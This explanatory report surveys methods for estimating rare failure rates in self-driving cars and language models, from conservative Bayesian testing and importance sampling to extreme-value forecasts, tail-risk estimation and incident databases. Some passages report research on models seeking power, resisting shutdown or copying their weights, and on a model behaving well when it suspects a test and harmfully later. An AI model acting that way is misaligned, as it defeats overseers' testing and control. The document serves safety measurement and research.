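After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. For a 50% chance of a billion more, the observer would need to have already seen a billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million without failing, must be close to that conclusion before testing starts.

That belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n earlier projects. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so five successes out of five leave a one-in-seven chance of failure. They judged that combining such a record with a long failure-free test would help, but not dramatically.

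Some readers took the paper to set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure per 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They thought the paper's main message still held.

#### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers can justify a prior this detailed, and when a test produces no failures, the details they make up can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some target. The method then searches all the priors consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable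 result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is at most ε, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below a higher rate p. For a clean test, the worst case puts all the confidence θ exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p. Each clean mile then favours ε over p only slightly, and n miles multiply the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)). The odds start at θ to 1 − θ and have to reach 19 to 1, so the required mileage is

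n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The formula also gives 273 million miles for 50% prior confidence and zero for 95%, because the assessor then has the required confidence before testing starts.

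So the saving is real only if the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it doesn't rely on machine learning. An equivalent is harder to think of for an assistant that answers open-ended questions, since a program that checks doses, for example, wouldn't cover the assistant's other answers.

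The conservative method also requires much more testing when failures occur. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 deaths, about the number expected in 5 billion miles at a rate 20% below that of human drivers. To support a claim of that rate, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would hardly ever have 43 deaths in so few miles, so the optimistic part of the prior no longer helps.

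An assessor also cannot safely reuse a worst-case prior for another question. The prior that gives the least confidence that the rate is below p may give an optimistic estimate of the average rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that this mistake always leads to overconfidence.

### What if engineers fix each failure?

The calculations so far assume that the system stays the same. If engineers instead fix each failure mode the first time it appears, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit applies. After t uses, each mode contributes at most 1/(et) to the expected failure rate, so N modes together contribute at most N/(et).

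For the assistant, with 2,005 failure modes and a million conversations, the limit is about 740 failures per million conversations. That is about 60 times the true remaining rate, which averages 11.8 per million, and about 50 times the rate before any repairs.

The limit is exact only when every mode has the same rate, 1/t. At a million conversations, the five common modes have this rate. The 2,000 rare modes are 200 times rarer, but the limit treats them as equally frequent. After 200 million conversations, the rare modes would have a rate of 1/t and the common ones would be gone, so the limit would be 369 incidents a month, close to the true average of 368.

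Bishop and Bloomfield expected the limit to be less than ten times too high for most realistic software. If the faults' failure rates are spread evenly over R powers of ten, and testing has reached the middle of that range, the limit is too high by a factor of about 2.3R/e, or 4.2 for five powers of ten. The limit is much less accurate for the assistant because nearly all its modes have failure rates far below the range that the test can reach. Measuring the initial failure rate as well would help. For a telephone exchange, this brought Bishop and Bloomfield's long-range predictions to within a factor of three.

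They also considered what happens when the assumptions fail:

- If engineers need to see a failure d times before they can fix it, the limit is d times as high. This could matter for a model that needs many examples before retraining corrects an error.
- If a repair introduces a new fault, that fault has its own limit of 1/(et), counted from the date of the repair. After a long enough time it makes little difference.
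- If people start using the software in a new way, the clock restarts for the faults that only the new use can trigger. The telephone exchange's reliability dipped after long service, apparently because new sites had different configurations and patterns of use.

### Simulating dangerous situations more often

A simulator can present dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each simulated failure by how likely its conditions are in reality, divided by how likely they were in the simulation.

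In an invented example, another vehicle cuts in front of a car on an icy road once in 100,000 trips, and the car crashes in one of every 100 such cases, or once per 10 million trips. Plain simulation would need about a billion trips to produce 100 crashes. If half of the simulated trips include ice and a cut-in, about 20,000 trips would produce as many. Each crash then counts as 1/50,000 of a crash, because the simulation made its conditions 50,000 times as common. The estimate is 100 ÷ 20,000 ÷ 50,000, or one in 10 million, which matches the original rate.

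The saving is so large because we knew exactly which situation was dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to find dangerous situations. They simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway with five other vehicles, whose behaviour they modelled on recorded traffic. The algorithm ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous, and made their conditions more common in the next batch. It learned to box the test car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, which is worthwhile but a small gain compared with the billions of miles in Kalra and Paddock's table.

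#### The region nobody simulated

Suppose the car in the invented example has another weakness. Once in a million trips it meets an overturned lorry across the road, and it always crashes. These lorries cause ten times as many crashes as the icy cut-ins, but the tester doesn't know about them. The 10,000 ordinary trips in the simulation have only a 1% chance of including one. The other 99% of the time, the tester reports about one crash per 10 million trips, give or take about 20%, when the true rate is 11 times as high.

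Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that the usual checks can fail to detect this. In a version of their example, a quantity follows a standard bell curve and is dangerous above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the upper region centres all the samples on 4, so almost none fall below −3. The estimate settles at about 3 in 100,000 and appears precise, but the true probability is 44 times as high.

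O'Kelly and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain simulation at four levels of danger for each of two driving systems. Importance sampling gave a lower estimate than the longest plain runs in seven of the eight comparisons, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. It may have partly missed a region of failures, which would produce this pattern. Chance may also explain some of it, and the eight comparisons are not independent because the levels overlap.

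To remedy this, Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a boundary slightly too wide around the dangerous region, which gives an upper limit instead of a best estimate. This assumes that anything more extreme than a dangerous case is also dangerous. That is reasonable for speeds and braking distances, but there is no obvious "more extreme" version of Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign.

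A simpler safeguard is to keep drawing part of the sample from ordinary conditions, as the invented example did. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends this mixture and describes a 2026 method that turns the results into an upper limit on the failure rate. The method worked better than plain simulation for a car's cruise control and for a small drone. For situations that nobody targeted, however, the tester must still rely on the rule of three. If 10,000 ordinary trips produce no crash, the upper limit on crashes from unsuspected causes is 3 in 10,000 trips, which is 3,000 times the rate from icy cut-ins. If the simulator contains no overturned lorries, no sampling method will produce one.

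### What voids the evidence?

Failures that graders miss weaken the upper limit, just as they distort the Good–Turing estimate. If graders notice only a fraction s of failures, the limit after a clean test is 3/(sn), so it doubles if they notice only half. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence had come to depend more on whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging each result could be trusted.

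Judging the result can be difficult even with complete records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may still have been unnecessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model they use. They also show that a log of failures that doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

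A change in the operational profile weakens the evidence, and we can sometimes calculate by how much. If no kind of use becomes more than c times as common as in the test, the upper limit rises by at most a factor of c. Suppose a test of a million conversations found no incidents, and conversations about children's doses then become ten times as common. In the worst case, all the remaining risk was in those conversations, and the limit rises from 300 incidents a month to 3,000. If a new kind of use was absent from the test, c is infinite and this calculation gives no upper limit.

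Updates to the system are harder to deal with. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software that the claim is about. Chambers goes further, arguing that changing one line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, invalidates all the safe hours recorded before the change. His example is a small change to a firewall rule that caused a worldwide outage at the internet company Cloudflare in July 2019.

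That seems too strict for a change that engineers have good reason to think harmless, but they need to be very confident before they can test the new version less. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If its developer releases a new version and is certain that it is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. With 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The last figure is so high because the old version started with 90% confidence that it had met its target, while the new version starts with only the confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

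Frequent releases make this problem worse for AI models. If a new version of the assistant replaces the old one every month, no version handles more than 100 million conversations. Even if a version caused no incidents in that time, the upper limit on its rate would still be three incidents a month, and the company would learn this just as the version was being replaced. Salako and Muhammad describe a partial solution called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys a few vehicles at first and adds more as they operate without failure. An assistant could likewise start with a small share of users, but a monthly schedule leaves little time for each stage.

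Repeated testing also weakens the 95% confidence. A version whose true failure rate is 3/n has a 5% chance of passing the test with no failures. Suppose the company changes the model after every failed test, tests again, and releases the first version that passes. If the changes don't affect the failure rate, one of the first 14 versions will more likely than not pass.

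## How can rare language model behaviour be forecast at deployment scale?

A tester who records only whether each answer was a failure learns little from a long run of successes. With a language model, the tester can learn more by repeating the same query thousands of times or, with access to the model's output probabilities, by calculating how likely it was to give an answer that it never gave. Researchers have used this extra information to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

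### Rare queries and rare answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a good answer many times and a harmful one once. A failure can therefore be rare because the query is unusual, or because the model gives an unusual answer to an ordinary query. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a particular behaviour on one try. If every query gets one answer, the failure rate for that behaviour is the average elicitation probability over all the queries users send.

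Suppose the failure rate is one in a million. One query in a million might fail every time, or every query might fail once in a million tries. The expected number of incidents is the same, and a test that tries each query once can't distinguish the two cases. Engineers have a particular query to find and fix only in the first case. In the second, anyone who asks often enough will eventually see a failure.

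Repeating questions and varying their wording helps to separate the two. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants, their average score fell to 86%, and the lowest was 80.5%.

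Random errors could explain most of this drop. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries gets all four right 89% of the time. If it instead always failed the same 3% of families and no others, its consistency score would stay at 97%. The five models also got at least one right answer in every family, so they didn't fail any family every time.

These failure rates don't represent ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an assistant that handles only text might do much better.

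In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For one of their measures, they run each task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0, although both have 50% accuracy.

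Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. Their separate safety score multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations. However, the worst violations count only four times as much as the mildest, so a failure mode that does 10,000 times as much harm as the others, like the one in the assistant example, would barely affect the score.

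Both studies deal with failures common enough to show up in a few tries. To look for rarer ones, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions from five models trained to refuse them, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer, but 74% of them at least once when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

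Some of these answers may be grading errors, because an automatic judge decided which ones were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would give 63% of the questions at least one "harmful" answer. The 18% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false alarm rate was lower than that, at least on that model's answers.

### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

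Jones and colleagues forecast how high elicitation probabilities will go when a model receives far more queries than a test contains. They start with a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, estimate the elicitation probability p of each one, and convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

The score spreads out very small probabilities. Raising the probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ adds 0.69 to the score, and so does raising it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, because each step halves the exponent. The score has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so a line drawn through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

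Next, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If one query in n scores at least s(n), the line has the form

s(n) = c + d × ln n,

where c and d come from the fit. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p shrinks as a power of n.

In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table, and the line gives the rest.

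| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a trillion | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3% | forecast |
| 1 million | 18% | forecast |

A test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet if the line holds throughout, the average failure rate is about 1.5 per million queries. About 60% of that rate comes from queries rarer than one in 100,000, so the estimate depends mostly on an unmeasured part of the line.

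The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line as that level rises. Jones and colleagues had no proof that elicitation scores belong to this type. They based this assumption partly on an analogy with language model training, where errors shrink predictably as computing power grows, and they suggested that future work could check all three types for each forecast.

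They used the line to forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each gets one answer.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main tests were about harmful information on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Jones and colleagues used small samples of these queries to forecast the results for samples of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for the aggregate risk. To save computing power, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of checking for every possible harmful answer.

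The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the average size of the errors, converted from logarithms into factors. A factor of 50 means the forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
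| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

The line was clearly better than the bell curve, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. Most forecasts of the worst-query risk were much closer, with 72% within a factor of ten. If that share and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from larger samples were better, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

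Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a system look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled usually 100 answers per query, and sometimes 500, and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

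Another set of tests covered misaligned actions, such as a model seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the sample has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. Jones and colleagues warned that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

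Much of the error comes from relying on only ten queries. When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts of behaviour frequency from many samples, the typical error for the substances fell from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4. A developer with only one sample can't do this, and the method doesn't give a margin of error for its forecasts.

The tests also cover a much shorter extrapolation than a large deployment would need. The longest forecasts of worst-query risk went from 100 queries to 90,000, nearly three orders of magnitude. A month's use of the assistant in the running example is 100 million conversations, five orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expected the method to work at larger scales, but measuring the true risk there would have been too expensive.

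#### Checking a forecast against real use

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on held-out queries from the same source, so their tests couldn't measure how accurate the forecasts remain when users change their behaviour. Comparing a forecast with the rate observed after release would test that as well. A developer would need to record the forecast before release, then take a random sample of real conversations and grade them by the same rule used for the forecast.

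A sample of a million conversations would be enough to detect a large error in a forecast of 10 failures per million. If the forecast was right, the sample would contain between 4 and 17 failures about 98% of the time. To check a forecast of one failure per 100 million, the developer would have to grade hundreds of millions of conversations.

The developer could do the check with less work by measuring elicitation probabilities for a sample of real queries and seeing whether the highest ones lie near the forecast line. This is possible even if no user has yet received a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues proposed similar monitoring, in which a developer tracks the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updates the forecast as queries come in. New measurements will reflect any change in users' queries.

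### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

If a query fails once in 10,000 tries, estimating its elicitation probability to within about 10% by repeating the query takes around a million answers. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed with importance sampling, which is also used to make dangerous situations more common in simulations of self-driving cars.

They drew answers from a proposal model, a modified copy of the target model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then gets a weight, which is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the copy. For k answers, the estimate is

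(1/k) × (sum of the weights of the harmful answers).

Suppose the target gives harmful answers to a query once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives the same answers once in ten. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, and 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500 gives the correct probability of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the target itself has only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

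Language models suit this method well because they assign an exact probability to every answer, so the weights can be calculated directly. To weight the simulated car journeys, someone had to estimate how often ice and a cut-in occur together on real roads.

Choosing the copy is the difficult part. A more heavily modified copy gives more harmful answers, but they may be unlike the target's. A few answers can then have very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. The estimate also leaves out any kind of harmful answer that the target gives but the copy never does. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the copy with the target, so that every answer the target could give remained possible. They used a tenth of the questions to choose the version likely to give the most stable estimates.

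#### What the method saved

On harmful questions, 1,000 answers from the copy generally gave about the same estimate as 10,000 answers from the target. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues reported needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts when asked ordinary but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour.

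The tests provide little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. A failure that occurs once in a million tries has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 answers, and the comparison left out every question for which the target gave no harmful answer. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which plain sampling can't confirm.

#### Small changes in wording

Estimates that take less compute made it possible to compare different wordings of the same question. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions, without trying to trick the target model. The probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one question, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. When the researchers sampled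 answers directly, the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle the same request from thousands of users. The average needs to cover the wordings people use, weighted by how often they use each one.

Angell and colleagues then put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same question in both. New users would also ask about things in neither set.

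The method needs access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. Angell and colleagues showed how to extend the formula to longer conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn, but that product can vary enormously after many turns, which may make the savings harder to achieve.

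### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Importance sampling still has to produce some failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has been trying to estimate the probability of a failure from a model's internal workings, even when nobody can find an input that causes it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example of a rare output whose probability is easy to estimate. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of one in 2²⁵⁶.

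The Alignment Research Center's main reason for studying tail risk is that a model could behave well whenever it suspects a test and cause harm later. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published by the center, argues that even a model very good at recognising tests would occasionally mistake one for real use. The model's probability of catastrophic behaviour in testing would be tiny, but still much higher than a harmless model's. A good enough estimate of that probability could reveal the difference even if the model never made the mistake during testing.

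The analyst approximates the distribution of the model's internal activity one layer at a time. The first layer's distribution is worked out from the distribution of inputs and approximated, for example, with a bell curve in many dimensions. The analyst then uses each layer's distribution to approximate the next. The last layers belong to a "catastrophe detector", a second neural network that flags catastrophic outputs, so the final step gives the probability of a catastrophe.

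Such estimates often assume that different parts of the network's activity are independent. In one of ARC's illustrations, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. But a shared cause could make this estimate far too low, as it could for the safeguards in a nuclear plant. If the same unusual inputs activate all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1%.

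#### Results on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word), and could run the model only about 65,000 times. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

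Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. A third recorded the model's internal activity just before the output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. In principle, this turns 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include one-in-a-billion events. The method works well only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

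Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method based on paired records, and both were better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the paired-record method because searching for bad inputs mostly leads to the familiar remedy of training the model on the inputs found. A method that needs no such inputs might also reduce failures that a search can't find.

The ranking partly reflects how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before comparing the estimates, they adjusted them using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests with a score that needs no such adjustment. In their tests, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. The paired-record method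 tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one record in ten passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, six stages give a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the method makes new artificial records from those that passed. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth than those from paired records, but were more scattered.

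Which method is better depends on how heavily underestimates and overestimates are penalised. On Wu and Hilton's scale, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 points and one ten times too high gets only 1.4, which favours the paired-record method. When both errors are penalised about equally, the staged method was better for two of the three models and roughly tied for the third. In a total risk estimate, consistent overestimation may be a more serious problem than scattered errors, which partly cancel when many numbers are added.

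#### Beating sampling on untrained networks

In its 2024 essay, ARC acknowledged that its approach had not yet surpassed importance sampling. In May 2026, it reported better results on a much simpler problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random, untrained weights. The researchers tracked the average activity in each layer, how the neurons' activity varied together, and the main departures from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

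For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than plain sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was greater for rare events, because plain sampling with N inputs is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1/N. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, using a similar amount of computation.

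Training makes the problem much harder because it can create complicated dependencies that strongly affect the output and that this method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says a competitive estimate of this kind would be a major research breakthrough for a 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small models. Commercial language models have billions of parameters, so developers can't yet use this approach to estimate deployment risk.

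### From separate forecasts to a total

All these methods estimate the probability of a behaviour that someone has defined in advance. Jones and colleagues needed a separate forecast for each of their 19 substances, and none of those forecasts would show whether the model gets children's drug doses wrong. ARC's estimates would cover only what the catastrophe detector detects.

A developer who wants a total must therefore first choose which behaviours to include, and the number matters because each forecast requires many answers from the model. With 1,000 queries and 100 answers to each, one forecast takes 100,000 answers. Separate forecasts for all 2,005 of the assistant's failure modes would take about 200 million answers, which is about the number of conversations the assistant has in two months. Several behaviours can share the same answers if they arise from the same queries. Importance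 sampling reduces the number of answers but may require a different copy of the model for each kind of behaviour.

The developer must then convert each forecast into incidents per conversation. Suppose one in every 100,000 conversations asks about a certain dangerous substance, and the average elicitation probability for those queries is one in 1,000. The assistant will then give out harmful information about the substance in one of every 100 million conversations, or about once a month. The share of conversations that ask about the substance has to come from the operational profile, because the forecast doesn't provide it.

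None of Jones and colleagues' three quantities can simply be added across behaviours. The worst-query risk describes one query, and the behaviour frequency counts risky queries instead of failures. The aggregate risk R is a probability, but if every elicitation probability is small, the developer can convert it into an expected number of failures, −ln(1 − R). An aggregate risk of 63% corresponds to one expected failure, so two behaviours that each carry that risk give two expected failures in total.

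Some failures involve more than one behaviour. For example, an answer might give a wrong dose and cite a made-up study to support it. If wrong doses occur in 5 conversations per million, made-up studies in 4, and both together in 2, the total is 7 failed conversations per million, but adding the separate forecasts gives 9. One solution is to put the behaviours in a fixed order and count each failed conversation only under the first that applies. This order has to be in the grading rule before forecasting begins.

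A developer could avoid double counting by making a single forecast for "any failure". This works for a plain count of failures, but it can make the extreme-value method inaccurate. The ten riskiest queries in a small sample might all involve one behaviour whose elicitation probabilities rise slowly with the number of queries. A line fitted to those queries would then fail to account for another behaviour whose probabilities are lower in the sample but rise faster, and which causes most of the failures at deployment scale. Separate forecasts for broad groups of behaviour would reduce this problem but require more grading.

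Behaviours that nobody named need a separate allowance. The developer can grade a random sample of real conversations for any kind of harm and use it to estimate the missing mass, which is the combined rate of the failure modes not yet seen. This estimate should exclude failures that match a named behaviour, since the forecasts already include them. It will be much less precise than a good forecast for a named behaviour, because the extreme-value method can't extrapolate the rate of a behaviour that no grader has defined.

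## What do incident records show about rare failures?

A failure that no grader has defined can still come to light after release, if it harms someone and a journalist, court or regulator describes what happened. Several organisations collect these accounts. The collections are useful for finding failure modes that assessors hadn't thought of, but they are a poor source of failure rates.

### The main collections

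Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly from the press, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review them and number each new incident. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 additions between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and mostly automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, an increase of about 33 a day. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then examine about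 1,000 AI-related events a day, discard most of them, and label the rest as incidents or hazards.

The third collection, a tracker introduced in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, takes all of its 1,600 incidents from the AIID, so it isn't a separate source. A language model sorts the incidents by risk, cause and severity of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the model's labels match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' labels match each other.

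#### How much falls into small categories?

The AIID publishes an automatic classification of 988 of its incidents under MIT's scheme, which has 23 subdomains of risk. The five largest subdomains hold 750 incidents, and the other 18 hold the remaining 238, or 24%. The classifier labeled very few incidents "other", using it for 8 whose cause it could not attribute to a human or an AI, 8 with no clear timing, and 12 with no clear intent. The subdomains have no "other" option, so every incident must be assigned to one of the 23.

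The 24% doesn't measure the share of harm that comes from rare failures, because the largest subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness" (253 incidents), covers almost any way a system can perform badly. A robotaxi that drives into floodwater and a name-reading system that skips graduates at a college ceremony could both belong there, though no single fix would prevent both.

A category may also contain few incidents for reasons unrelated to how often the harm occurs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows at most three incidents a year under socioeconomic and environmental harm. These harms, such as worse jobs or higher energy use, tend to build up gradually, often with no single event for a reporter to write about.

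### Why the counts are not rates

To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how much people used the systems, and none of these collections records that. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, a 2.25-fold increase over the two years. If people used AI systems five times as much in 2024 as in 2022, the number of incidents per use fell by more than half. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI.

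The counts also depend on what journalists find interesting. An analysis of press coverage by the AI Incident Database found that robots and self-driving cars were both prominent from 2015 to 2018, after which reports on self-driving cars grew rapidly and coverage of robots declined significantly. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its entries into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage rises for some, falls for others, and fluctuates for the rest. A change in the number of entries could reflect a change in harm, in AI use, or in what editors choose to cover.

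The people who maintain a collection also affect which incidents it includes. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that Atherton counted come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. In the three months before, he had searched news sources across the Balkans in a similar way. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Some incidents are also added years after they happen. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alerts failed to warn millions of people in Turkey, and the case entered the database more than three years later.

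A single event can produce several entries. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to be misclassified as separate events. This is especially likely with court cases, which return to the news for years. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

Many entries don't describe a failure. Of nine entries dated 2 December, the monitor labelled six as hazards, and five of those were public warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction and one from the Greek prime minister about deepfakes.

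People choose the categories after the incidents have happened, and different schemes divide the same incidents differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes one scheme based on the harm done and another based on the system's goals, its methods and the technical cause of the failure. An assessor who wants to know which failures one repair would prevent needs the scheme that includes technical causes, while a regulator deciding which victims need protection may prefer the one based on harm.

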